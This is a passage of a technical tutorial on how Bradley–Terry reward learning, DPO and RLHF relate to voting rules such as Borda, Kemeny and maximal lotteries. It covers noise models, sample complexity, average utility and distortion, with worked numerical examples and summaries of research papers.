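The requirement for a finite minimum also matters more for DPO. If a dataset contains only A and C, and A wins every time, the DPO loss keeps falling as C's probability shrinks relative to A's, whatever the value of β. Reward learning has the same problem on such data, but once training stops at some finite reward, the KL penalty in the next stage still limits the policy. DPO has no such stage, and because its loss depends only on the probability ratios between compared responses, it also doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

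### When the conditions fail

Real reward models score every response with one shared set of parameters, so they can't set each score independently. This can violate even unanimity, the requirement that one response rank above another if every voter prefers it. Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which leads to Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. Near-duplicate responses change the Borda scores, but the theorem still holds.

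The theorem also depends on the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, assumes normally distributed noise. The derivative of its loss also contains the predicted share minus the recorded share, but multiplies this difference by a weight that grows with the size of the pair's predicted gap. Predicted and recorded win rates therefore need not match, so the order can differ slightly from Borda's.

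Noothigattu and colleagues randomly sampled pairwise shares for three alternatives, always with majorities for a over b, a over c and b over c. The Bradley–Terry fit departed from the order a, b, c in 16.6% of cases and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%. To calculate the exact rate for Borda, let X, Y and Z be the amounts by which the shares for a over b, a over c and b over c exceed one half. Borda puts b above a when Z > 2X + Y, and c above b when X > Y + 2Z. Each has a probability of 1/12, so Borda departs from the majority order in one sixth of cases, or 16.7%. The Bradley–Terry rate matches this, as it should since it ranks by Borda score, and the Thurstone–Mosteller rate is slightly higher.

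### When some pairs get more comparisons than others

The most common failure is probably that annotators compare some pairs more often than others. A developer might, for example, request extra judgments on close calls. With n(y,z) comparisons between y and z, the condition for the minimum becomes

$$\sum_{z\neq y} n(y,z)\,\sigma\left(r(y)-r(z)\right)=\text{wins of }y$$

Total predicted wins still equal total actual wins. But the function that turns a response's reward into its total predicted wins now differs between responses, so the second half of the proof no longer works.

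In the lock-picking example, suppose the shares stay the same but annotators compare A with B more often than they compare either with C. If they compare A with B twice as often, A and B get equal rewards. Above that ratio B gets the higher reward, and at four times as often its reward is 0.19 higher than A's. The average pairwise shares are still 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B.

With three responses, there is always a distribution D that would have produced the same proportions of comparisons. For instance, comparing A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs is equivalent to a D that gives C probability one fifth, the threshold found earlier. The fit then follows a weighted Borda score, though with weights that nobody chose. With four responses, there are six pairs but only four probabilities in D, so usually no such distribution exists.

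Noothigattu and colleagues give an extreme case in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. Each alternative wins all its comparisons with one rival and loses all those with the other, so each has an average win share of one half and Borda gives a three-way tie. The Bradley–Terry fit puts a's reward about 4.7 above b's, with c's halfway between. They prefer to rank a above b here, which is reasonable if the hundred wins are much stronger evidence than the single ones. But if annotators just happened to be given that pair more often, the order of the rewards partly reflects how the comparisons were allocated.

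Missing pairs can do more damage. If the lock-picking dataset leaves out the comparison of A with C, each of the two is connected only to B, against which each has a share of 0.4. Their rewards are then equal, even though all five annotators prefer A. With four responses the result can be worse than a tie. Here are ten annotators, all of whom prefer a to b:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | c, a, b, d |
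| 3 | a, b, d, c |
| 1 | a, c, b, d |
| 1 | a, d, b, c |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |

Suppose the dataset compares only a with c, b with d, and c with d, and the first response in each pair wins 0.6, 0.8, and 0.5 of the comparisons, respectively. Rewards of 0.41 for a, 1.39 for b, and 0 for both c and d fit these shares perfectly. This puts b almost one point above a, even though every annotator prefers a to b. The error arises with consistent annotators and a freely fitted score for each response, and more data on the same three pairs would not fix it. A few comparisons of a with b would at least reveal the problem, because the model would predict them badly.

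Uneven counts also matter when developers merge datasets. If every pair has the same number of comparisons within each dataset, the Bradley–Terry fit to the merged data keeps any order on which both datasets agree, as Borda does. Noothigattu and colleagues show that uneven counts can reverse such an order. In both of their datasets, a beats c by 6–4. In the first, c also beats b by 100–1, and in the second, b also beats a by 100–1. The fit to each dataset alone puts a above c by 0.41. Together, the two lopsided results imply that c is far better than a, and the merged fit puts c ahead by about 3.9. They reasonably regard this as sensible, since the merged data contain strong evidence that neither dataset had alone.

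Noothigattu and colleagues prove some guarantees that hold for any counts. Adding a record in which a beats b never reduces a's lead over any other response and never improves b's position relative to any other. They also prove a form of Pareto optimality: if a beats b more often than b beats a, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response, then b can't get the higher reward. This condition is about recorded wins and losses, not annotators' preferences, so it doesn't apply to the example with ten annotators, where the dataset contains no comparison of a with b.

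## Voting rules as estimates of a shared true ranking

Suppose annotators disagree only because they make mistakes. Then there is a true ranking of the responses, and a good voting rule is one that usually finds it. Which rule does so depends on the kind of mistakes annotators make.

A *noise model* describes those mistakes by giving the probability that an annotator submits any particular ranking, given each possible true ranking. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the possible true ranking that makes the annotators' submitted rankings most probable.

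### Condorcet's noise model

Condorcet supposed that an annotator orders each pair correctly with some probability p above one half, independently of the other pairs, and starts again if the result is a cycle. Statisticians now call this Mallows' model. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, write the probability of submitting the ranking σ when the truth is σ* as

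$$P(\sigma\mid\sigma^*)=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z},\qquad \varphi=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities across annotators adds their exponents, so the likelihood of a possible true ranking depends only on its total number of pairwise disagreements with the annotators. Since φ is below 1, the most likely ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the ranking that Kemeny's rule returns. Condorcet worked this out for two and three candidates, and Peyton Young solved the general case two centuries later.

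Condorcet also believed that the Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the response most likely to be best. Young (1988) points out in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that this isn't strictly true, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best response.

The lock-picking profile is an example, if we pretend for a moment that its five annotators are all estimating one truth. The ranking BAC disagrees with 4 of the fifteen pairwise votes, ABC with 5, ACB with 6, BCA with 9, CBA with 10 and CAB with 11. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the chance that a response is truly the best is the combined probability of the two rankings that start with it:

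| Accuracy p | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 43.8% | 40.2% | 16.0% |
| 0.60 | 46.5% | 47.4% | 6.1% |
| 0.70 | 37.4% | 62.0% | 0.5% |

BAC is the most likely ranking at every level of accuracy p. But when p is below about 0.594, A, the Borda winner, is the response most likely to be the best, because both rankings that start with A fit the votes fairly well, while BCA fits them badly.

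For a fixed set of votes, Borda finds the response most likely to be best if p is close enough to one half, meaning annotators are barely better than chance, while Kemeny's winner is the better guess if annotators are reliable. When p is near one half, the likelihood of a ranking falls almost linearly with its number of disagreements with the votes, so only the average number of disagreements over all rankings that start with x matters. Any two other responses appear in each order in half of those rankings, so contests between them add the same amount to the average for every x. The averages therefore differ only because of the number of votes x receives in its own contests, which is its Borda total.

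### A noise model for every scoring rule

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, turned the problem around. They started from a voting rule and looked for a noise model that would justify it. For positional scoring rules there always is one. If w is the truly best response, let the probability of a ranking that puts w in place k be proportional to 2 to the power of s(k), the points for that place. The likelihood of all the rankings is then

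$$\prod_i 2^{\,s(\mathrm{pos}_i(w))}=2^{\,\sum_i s(\mathrm{pos}_i(w))}$$

up to a constant. The exponent is the total score of w, so the response with the highest score is the maximum-likelihood estimate. A similar model justifies the complete ranking by score.

With Borda points 2, 1 and 0, an annotator puts the best of three responses first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and third with probability 1/7. In the lock-picking example, A has 7 points and B has 6, so A is twice as likely as B to be the best. With plurality points, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. B has three first places and A has two, so B is twice as likely as A to be the best.

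A developer could check which of the two models fits better. Under plurality's model, an annotator who misses the best response is as likely to rank it last as second, while under Borda's, each place is half as likely as the one above it. If the other responses are ranked in random order, the right number of points for a place is the logarithm of the probability that an annotator puts the best response there. Suppose that on test prompts with known answers, annotators put the best of three responses first 60% of the time, second 30% and third 10%. If the points are rescaled so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0, second place is worth log 3/log 6, or about 0.61.

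With three or more responses, no Condorcet method is a maximum likelihood estimator of the best response if annotators make their mistakes independently. Under independence, the likelihood of two merged datasets is the product of their separate likelihoods, so a response that maximizes the likelihood on each dataset also maximizes it on the merged dataset. Condorcet methods violate this property, which is called reinforcement.

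Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for complete rankings. Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs do not satisfy it even for rankings. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two datasets for each of these three rules on which the rule returns the same complete ranking, but a different winner when the datasets are merged. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places, satisfies reinforcement for rankings but not for winners.

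Without the independence assumption, every rule would qualify trivially, because one could choose a noise model that gives zero probability to any profile on which the rule would be wrong.

### How many rankings it takes

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah think that requiring a voting rule to be a maximum-likelihood estimator is too strict, since a rule can be good without being the best for a particular noise model. They ask how many rankings a rule needs to recover the whole true order with probability at least 1 − ε under Mallows' model.

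No rule needs fewer than Kemeny with random tie-breaking. But every rule with pairwise majority consistency, including Copeland and ranked pairs, comes close. In Mallows' model an annotator orders two neighbors in the true ranking correctly with probability exactly p, and pairs further apart at least as reliably. With n annotators, the chance that the majority gets a given pair wrong (or ties) is at most exp(−n(2p−1)²/2). There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so all the majorities are right with probability at least 1 − ε once

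$$n\ge\frac{2}{(2p-1)^2}\,\ln\frac{m(m-1)}{2\varepsilon}$$

(The constant in the paper's proof is too optimistic because the proof applies a standard inequality to votes of +1 and −1 as if their range were one instead of two. This doesn't affect the growth rate.) With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, about 240 rankings are enough for four responses and 340 for ten. The number grows only with the logarithm of m, and Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove that no rule can achieve slower growth.

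Plurality does much worse. It counts only first places, so it can't order the two worst responses until at least one of them has come first in some ranking. With ten responses and p = 0.75, that happens about once in 7,400 rankings, while 55 rankings are enough for the majority-based rules. The number of rankings plurality needs grows exponentially with m. This matters less when only the winner is needed, a problem for which Flavio Chierichetti and Jon Kleinberg found plurality not far from optimal.

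For positional rules that give every place a different number of points, the paper proves an upper bound proportional to

$$(\beta^*)^2\,m^2\ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon}$$

where β* is the largest step between neighboring places divided by the smallest. Borda's steps are equal, so β* is 1, the lowest possible value. With ten responses, Dowdall's steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/90, which gives a β* of 45 and multiplies the bound by about 2,000. These are upper bounds, so the rules may need far fewer rankings in practice.

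### Counting wins in pairwise data

Most preference data come as separate comparisons instead of complete rankings. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014) examines which algorithms converge to an optimal ranking as comparisons accumulate. Rank centrality, a relative of Google's PageRank, and HodgeRank, a least-squares method, converge if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Borda counting and maximum-likelihood fitting of the Bradley–Terry model converge under a weaker "low-noise" condition. A new algorithm based on support vector machines, a standard classification method, converges under an even weaker condition.

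Rajkumar and Agarwal found it surprising that a Bradley–Terry fit works on data that violate its assumption. The Borda theorem explains why it does. With balanced comparisons, the fit orders responses by Borda score, so it finds the majority ranking whenever the majority winner of each pair also has the higher average share. The lock-picking shares don't meet this condition, because B wins a majority against A but A has the higher average share.

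In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright (2015) assume no noise model and rank responses by the number of comparisons each one wins. They call this Copeland counting, but it is usually called Borda, because it counts individual votes won rather than majority contests won.

There are r rounds, and in each round every pair has a probability q of getting a comparison. The score τ(x) is the probability that x beats a response drawn at random from all m, with a half for a draw of x itself. Let Δ be the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one. If

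$$\Delta\ge 8\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{m\,q\,r}}$$

then counting wins identifies the top k responses with an error probability of at most m^(−14). If the same holds for every gap between neighbors, it recovers the full ranking with an error of at most m^(−13). The product mqr is roughly the number of comparisons in which each response takes part, so halving the gap quadruples the data required.

No method can do substantially better. If gaps may be as small as 1/7 of the same square root, every method fails at least one time in seven on some set of true win probabilities. This lower bound assumes at least seven responses and enough comparisons that few responses have none. It holds even when we know that the data follow Bradley–Terry, so that knowledge can reduce the worst-case data requirement by at most a constant factor.

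The proof does not require a model because each count is a sum of independent outcomes, so its average approaches the score no matter what produced them. If Bradley–Terry holds, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by true reward.

The theorem's constants are far too conservative for deciding how many comparisons to collect. A weaker version, with 4 in place of 8, bounds the probability of error by m^(−2). For the lock-picking shares, where A's score is 0.067 higher than B's, this version requires about 1,320 comparisons per pair to guarantee an error probability of at most 1/9. However, just 100 comparisons per pair reduce the chance of ranking A and B wrongly to about 3%.

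Shah and Wainwright compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley–Terry data, on simulations with 500 items. In all five settings where the gaps were large enough for the theorem, counting found the top 125 items every time. Spectral MLE matched it on Bradley–Terry and Thurstone data but often failed on the other data, and took about 100,000 times as long. Counting also did better on three sets of comparisons by Mechanical Turk workers, who judged distances between cities, the pitch of piano notes and the number of spelling mistakes in a text. The workers got between 17% and 40% of the answers wrong. Each set had only 8 to 16 items, so these results are weaker evidence than the simulations.

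### Complete rankings or only winners

Alovisetti and colleagues assume that responses have true utilities, which annotators perceive with log-concave noise. They calculate how much more data is needed if annotators name only the best response on a slate instead of ranking the whole slate. They require the estimated ranking to be ε-accurate, where ε is now a difference in utility, so the ranking may reverse two responses only if their utilities differ by less than ε.

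With complete rankings, the number of judgments needed in the worst case grows as

$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where V is an upper limit on the variance of the noise. With winners only, it grows as

$$\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where P_min is the probability that the response least likely to win comes first. Both rates leave out logarithmic factors, and Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on them otherwise. With m responses, P_min is at most 1/m. If the worst of ten responses wins once in a thousand judgments, the second bound is a thousand times the first.

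The algorithm for complete rankings collects rankings until it has estimated every pairwise share precisely enough, while the algorithm for winners compares how often each response wins. Both require V to be known in advance.

An earlier analysis by Aadirupa Saha and Aditya Gopalan derived a rate without P_min for the Plackett–Luce model. It measured mistakes by differences in exp(u), where u is the utility, and these differences are tiny between two bad responses even if one is much worse. That is fine for picking the best of several samples, where confusing the two worst is harmless, but a reward model that has to steer a policy away from the very worst responses needs the stricter measure. It is still an open problem how much data annotators must provide if they name, for example, their top three responses.

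### Learning the points from known orderings

If the correct order of some responses is known, a developer can choose the points for each rank position that best reproduce that order. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2016) studies this for settings such as online courses, where each student ranks a few classmates' exams and a teacher could grade a sample. Similarly, annotators could rank answers to math problems, and a program could check some of those answers.

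Each known ordering "x above y" has a weight reflecting its importance, and the aim is to choose the points for each place so that the satisfied orderings have the greatest total weight. Each ordering translates into a linear inequality. If x is in first place two more times than y, and y is in third place seven more times and in fourth place one more time than x, then x finishes ahead exactly when 2s₁ − 7s₃ − s₄ > 0, where sᵢ is the number of points for place i.

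That inequality comes from an example with ten people, who each rank four of seven alternatives, and five known orderings with a total weight of 12. Three of the five contradict each other whatever the points, so the best any vector can do is give up the lightest of these, with a weight of 2. Here is how several vectors score:

| Rule | Points | Weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Best vector | 4, 4, 1, 0 | 10 |
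| 3-approval | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 9 |
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 7 |

If last place scores zero, the inequality above requires third place to score less than 2/7 of first. Another ordering requires third place to score more than 1/7 of second. Both hold if first and second place score the same and third place scores a quarter as much. Borda gives third place a third of first place's score, which exceeds the 2/7 limit.

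Each ordering cuts the space of possible vectors in two, so an exact algorithm can list the resulting regions and pick the best. With d places and C orderings, its running time grows roughly as C^d, which is polynomial for a fixed d. But Caragiannis and colleagues report that even with six places, the algorithm performs poorly with many orderings. When d is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a solution within a factor of 23/24 of the best.

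A much simpler method tries each of the d approval rules and keeps the best one, which always achieves at least 1/d of the maximum. Any vector of non-increasing points is a weighted sum of approval vectors, so every ordering that the best vector satisfies also holds under at least one approval rule. One of the d rules must therefore satisfy at least 1/d of those orderings. A refinement that allows k different values among the points guarantees 1/⌈d/k⌉ of the maximum, but its computation grows roughly as C^k.

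No fixed vector has such a guarantee. For each one, including Borda, there is a dataset on which it satisfies none of the orderings while another vector satisfies them all. These are worst cases, though, and on two real datasets and simulated Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce data, standard rules and the approximate methods both recovered almost all the known orderings. When annotators' mistakes are well behaved, learning the points probably improves little on Borda.

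### When the disagreement is real

If the three annotators who prefer a refusal to a lock-picking lesson aren't mistaken, there is no true ranking for a voting rule to recover. Some of the mathematics still applies, but it means something different.

Shah and Wainwright's theorem holds whether or not people's disagreements come from error, because its target is the population's Borda order, which exists in either case. One of their simulations mixed two groups with opposite preferences, and counting still found the items with the highest scores. The theorem can't show that the highest score is the right thing to want. The Borda theorem for reward learning also applies whether or not disagreements come from error, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count random lapses of judgment as hidden context too.

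The logarithmic bound for majority-based rules still holds with the population's narrowest majority margin in place of 2p − 1, provided the majorities form no cycle. If a large population splits as the lock-picking annotators do, that margin is 0.2, and about 205 randomly chosen annotators are enough to find the majority order B, A, C with 95% confidence. Training and clearer instructions can raise p, which measures how careful people are, but better annotators won't help if the margin is close to zero, because the margin depends on what people want.

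The results of Alovisetti and colleagues are weakened more. In their model, a pairwise share depends only on the difference between two utilities. No utilities reproduce the lock-picking shares, for the same reason that no Bradley–Terry rewards do. With enough rankings, the algorithm would still return B, A, C, but ε-accuracy has no meaning because there are no common utilities for that order to approximate.

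Scoring rules can be justified by a likelihood argument, and also by a utility argument that applies when people have different values. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model if and only if it maximizes total utility for some utility function. The points for second place can therefore represent either how often annotators misplace the best response or how satisfied someone is to get their second choice, and these two quantities need not be equal. If a developer learns the points from math problems, they reflect annotators' errors. Using the same points to decide whether a model should explain lock-picking assumes that they also measure people's satisfaction.

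## Borda scores compared with average utility

A *utility* is a number that measures how much a person benefits from a response. When annotators hold different values, there may be no true ranking to recover, but a developer could still reasonably want the reward model to rank responses by their average utility across annotators. Bradley–Terry training on balanced comparisons ranks them by Borda score instead. The two rankings often agree, but they can differ sharply when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else.

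The usual argument for averaging utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) relies on it. According to the theorem, if a society's preferences between uncertain prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights or provide a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

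### When the two rankings agree

Split a response's utility for a person into its average over the population and that person's deviation from the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order by average utility if the deviations are independent from one response to the next and all have the same distribution. (The difference between two deviations must also be able to fall close to zero on either side, as it can when the deviations are normal or uniform.)

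Suppose a has a higher average utility than b. Against any third response c, a has the same spread of deviations as b but a higher average, so a wins at least as often as b does. a also beats b more than half the time, so a has the higher Borda score.

Careless mistakes might well satisfy this condition, but conflicting values usually don't. In the lock-picking profile, an annotator who dislikes the clear explanation also dislikes the clumsy one, so the deviations for A and C aren't independent. Deviations also vary more for a divisive response than for one that everybody finds tolerable.

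Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample with three groups of annotators, who always choose the response with the higher utility:

| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda score** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Borda elects b, although a has more than twice b's average utility. A majority prefers a to each of the others by 60% to 40%, and b to c by 90% to 10%. A Condorcet method would therefore rank them a, b, c, which is also their order by average utility.

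This example doesn't show that Condorcet methods are better in general. If the first group's utility for a were 4 instead of 10, nobody's ranking would change, but the averages would be 2.4, 2.8 and 2. Borda, rather than the majority, would then give the right order.

### Why comparisons cannot identify the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure can always recover the order by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof needs only two responses and two possible populations. Response a has utility 0 for everyone, and half of each population prefers b:

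| Population | Utility of b for one half | Utility of b for the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both populations, b wins exactly half of its comparisons with a. A procedure that receives only comparisons must return the same order for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

These annotators never choose the response they like less. Real people make mistakes when two options are close, so their choices reveal something about how strongly they feel. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with its lead in utility, the pairwise share would depend only on the *average* lead, and ranking by Borda score would match ranking by average utility. But Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other relationship, two populations can produce identical pairwise shares and differ in average utility. The Bradley–Terry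 curve, for example, flattens at both ends, so someone with an enormous preference adds little more to the share than someone with a fairly strong one.

### How Borda discounts strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues also express the Borda score in terms of utilities:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_i\left[F_i\left(u_i(y)\right)\right]$$

Here u_i(y) is the utility of response y for annotator i, and F_i converts it into a percentile, the fraction of all responses that this annotator likes less (counting ties as half). Average utility is the same formula without the conversion. Borda averages the annotators' percentiles, so an annotator's favorite response contributes the same amount whether it is much better or only slightly better than their next choice.

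If an annotator's utilities for the possible responses are roughly normally distributed, increasing a response's utility from the average to one standard deviation above it raises the response by 34 percentile points. An increase from two standard deviations above the average to three raises it by only 2. Borda therefore gives very high and very low utilities less weight than average utility does.

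Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units because they learn how to afford college. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so training makes the assistant mention it less.

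This is a strong case against the discount, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Percentiles run from 0 to 1 for everyone, so people with extreme preferences have no more influence than anyone else, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether one person's 10 is really larger than another's 3.

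Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, and mention the classic criticism that this favors bland responses over distinctive ones. But Borda scores reflect only how people rank responses, not how strongly they object to them. In the college example, the Borda winner leaves a fifth of the users much worse off. The description therefore holds only if both people object most strongly to the responses they rank lowest and different people's objections are about equally strong.

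### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

If one score hides disagreement, a developer can train the model to predict a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and predicts that a beats b with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

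where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, as usual.

Comparisons give some information about how much annotators disagree about a response. A response that half the annotators love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against good and bad opponents alike, and a wide distribution of scores fits that pattern better than any single score. Because the spread of that distribution reflects disagreement rather than a shortage of data, it doesn't vanish as the dataset grows.

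Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The prompts in the two halves were so different that a model could guess which objective applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

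Explained variance is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between responses' means rather than from the spread around each mean. For the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions had lower explained variance when the training data mixed the two objectives, even though no label identified them.

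The spread also allows a cautious way of choosing responses. Instead of the mean, the developer can rank responses by the first percentile of their predicted utility, which penalizes those that some judgments rate very badly. The researchers applied this to pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one:

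| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by first percentile | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
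| Categorical, ranked by first percentile | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best result cuts the rate of harmful preferences from 25.1% to 13.4% but lowers helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. All of the improvement comes from ranking cautiously, because both new models do worse than the standard one when they rank by the mean. The experiment tested reward models built on Llama-2-7B, but no chatbots trained with them.

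A cautious ranking doesn't always favor the safer response, though. On the lock-picking profile, the mean-and-variance version can match all three pairwise shares almost exactly. It gives A and C narrow distributions close together, with A slightly ahead, and gives B, the refusal, a very wide one with a somewhat higher mean. In this fit, all the disagreement is about the refusal. Ranking by the mean puts the refusal first, but ranking by the first percentile puts the lock-picking lesson first. The method draws each response's utility independently, so it can't represent the more natural explanation that people disagree about lock-picking lessons in general.

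### Distortion

Nobody can identify the best response for certain, but a rule may still guarantee a decent one. A rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

If people always choose the response they prefer, the guarantees are dismal. Suppose 51% of annotators gain almost nothing from b and 49% gain a great deal from a. Borda elects b, and the ratio has no upper limit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain much better guarantees by assuming that people choose with some randomness. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each annotator follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability

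$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\eta\left(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\right)\right)}$$

The number η measures how sharply choices follow utilities, and everyone shares the same η. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, the letter that usually stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) Their results depend on the quantity

$$K=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is the slope of the choice curve at a utility gap of zero, divided by its average slope up to a gap of one. If the curve were a straight line, K would be 1.

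| η | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | K | K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When each annotator contributes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below K for every number of responses. The proof uses an example with one excellent response and many mediocre ones. Take η = 5, and suppose about 20% of annotators have utility 1 for response a and 0 for everything else, while the others have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for everything else. The minority's stronger preferences exactly offset the majority's weaker ones, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The comparisons therefore can't be used to identify a, and with many responses a rule almost certainly picks a different one. The average utility is 0.20 for a and 0.08 for every other response, a ratio of about 2.5. Smaller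 utilities for the mediocre responses bring the ratio up to K.

Maximal lotteries achieve this optimum. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin, so a response drawn from it wins at least half the time on average against the best response x*. Because the choice curve lies between two straight lines, Gölz and colleagues can bound that average win rate:

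$$0\le P(\text{lottery over }x^*)-\tfrac12\le \eta\left(L\,U(\text{lottery})-\ell\,U(x^*)\right)$$

Here U is average utility, L is 1/4, and ℓ is L/K. Rearranging gives U(x*) ≤ K·U(lottery), as required. The distortion is about η/2 for large η.

For Borda, Gölz and colleagues have to use the straight-line bounds twice. The Borda winner beats a random response at least half the time, so its utility is at least 1/K of an average response's. Comparing its Borda score with that of x*, which is no higher, adds a further loss. Together these give a distortion of at most K², roughly η²/4 when η is large. They also construct cases in which Borda's distortion is about η, twice the optimal distortion, so its worst case lies between about η and order η².

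The guarantees get worse as annotators become more consistent, because an annotator who always picks the better response gives no information about how much better it is, unlike one who picks it 60% of the time. With enough noise, Borda even elects the right winner in the counterexample with averages of 6, 2.8 and 2. If the utilities are divided by 10 to fit the scale and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, Borda elects a for every η up to about 22. At η = 22, annotators choose correctly 90% of the time when two utilities differ by only a tenth of the scale.

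All these ratios also depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. If the worst response to a prompt has a utility of 0.5, no rule can lose more than half of the best average utility, for any η. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how satisfied users will be.

### What changes under a KL constraint

Developers restrict how far the policy can move toward the winning response, so Gölz and colleagues also study a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model. They compare each method with the best policy within the same limit.

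Maximal lotteries keep the same guarantee if both the policy and its imagined opponents must stay within the limit, as in *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF). The earlier proof still works because the best allowed policy is one of those opponents. The guarantee holds for every reference model, every limit and every way of sampling the comparisons. It also holds for the more common KL penalty, but the benchmark is then the best policy no further from the reference model than the trained policy.

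The worst case is far worse for RLHF and grows at least exponentially in η. If developers can choose pairs in any proportions, instead of drawing the two responses independently, no function of η bounds the worst case.

A version of the exponential example with η = 10 shows how RLHF can choose an alternative with much lower average utility. Nearly everyone has utility 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, but 3 annotators in 10,000 have utility 1 for b and 0 for the rest. The comparisons contain c 10,000 times as often as a or b, so the rewards for a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Both nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of the few annotators who prefer it, so it gets the higher reward. If the reference model almost never produces c, the KL limit stops the policy from moving to c but lets it move between a and b. RLHF then chooses b, which has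 an average utility of 0.0003, compared with 0.1 for a.

The example requires annotators to spend nearly all their time on a response that the model hardly ever writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this for RLHF with clipped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows in proportion to η times B, up to logarithmic factors. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability in the reference model. When there is no mismatch between the two distributions, RLHF achieves the optimal order η, but not the optimal constant. The paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

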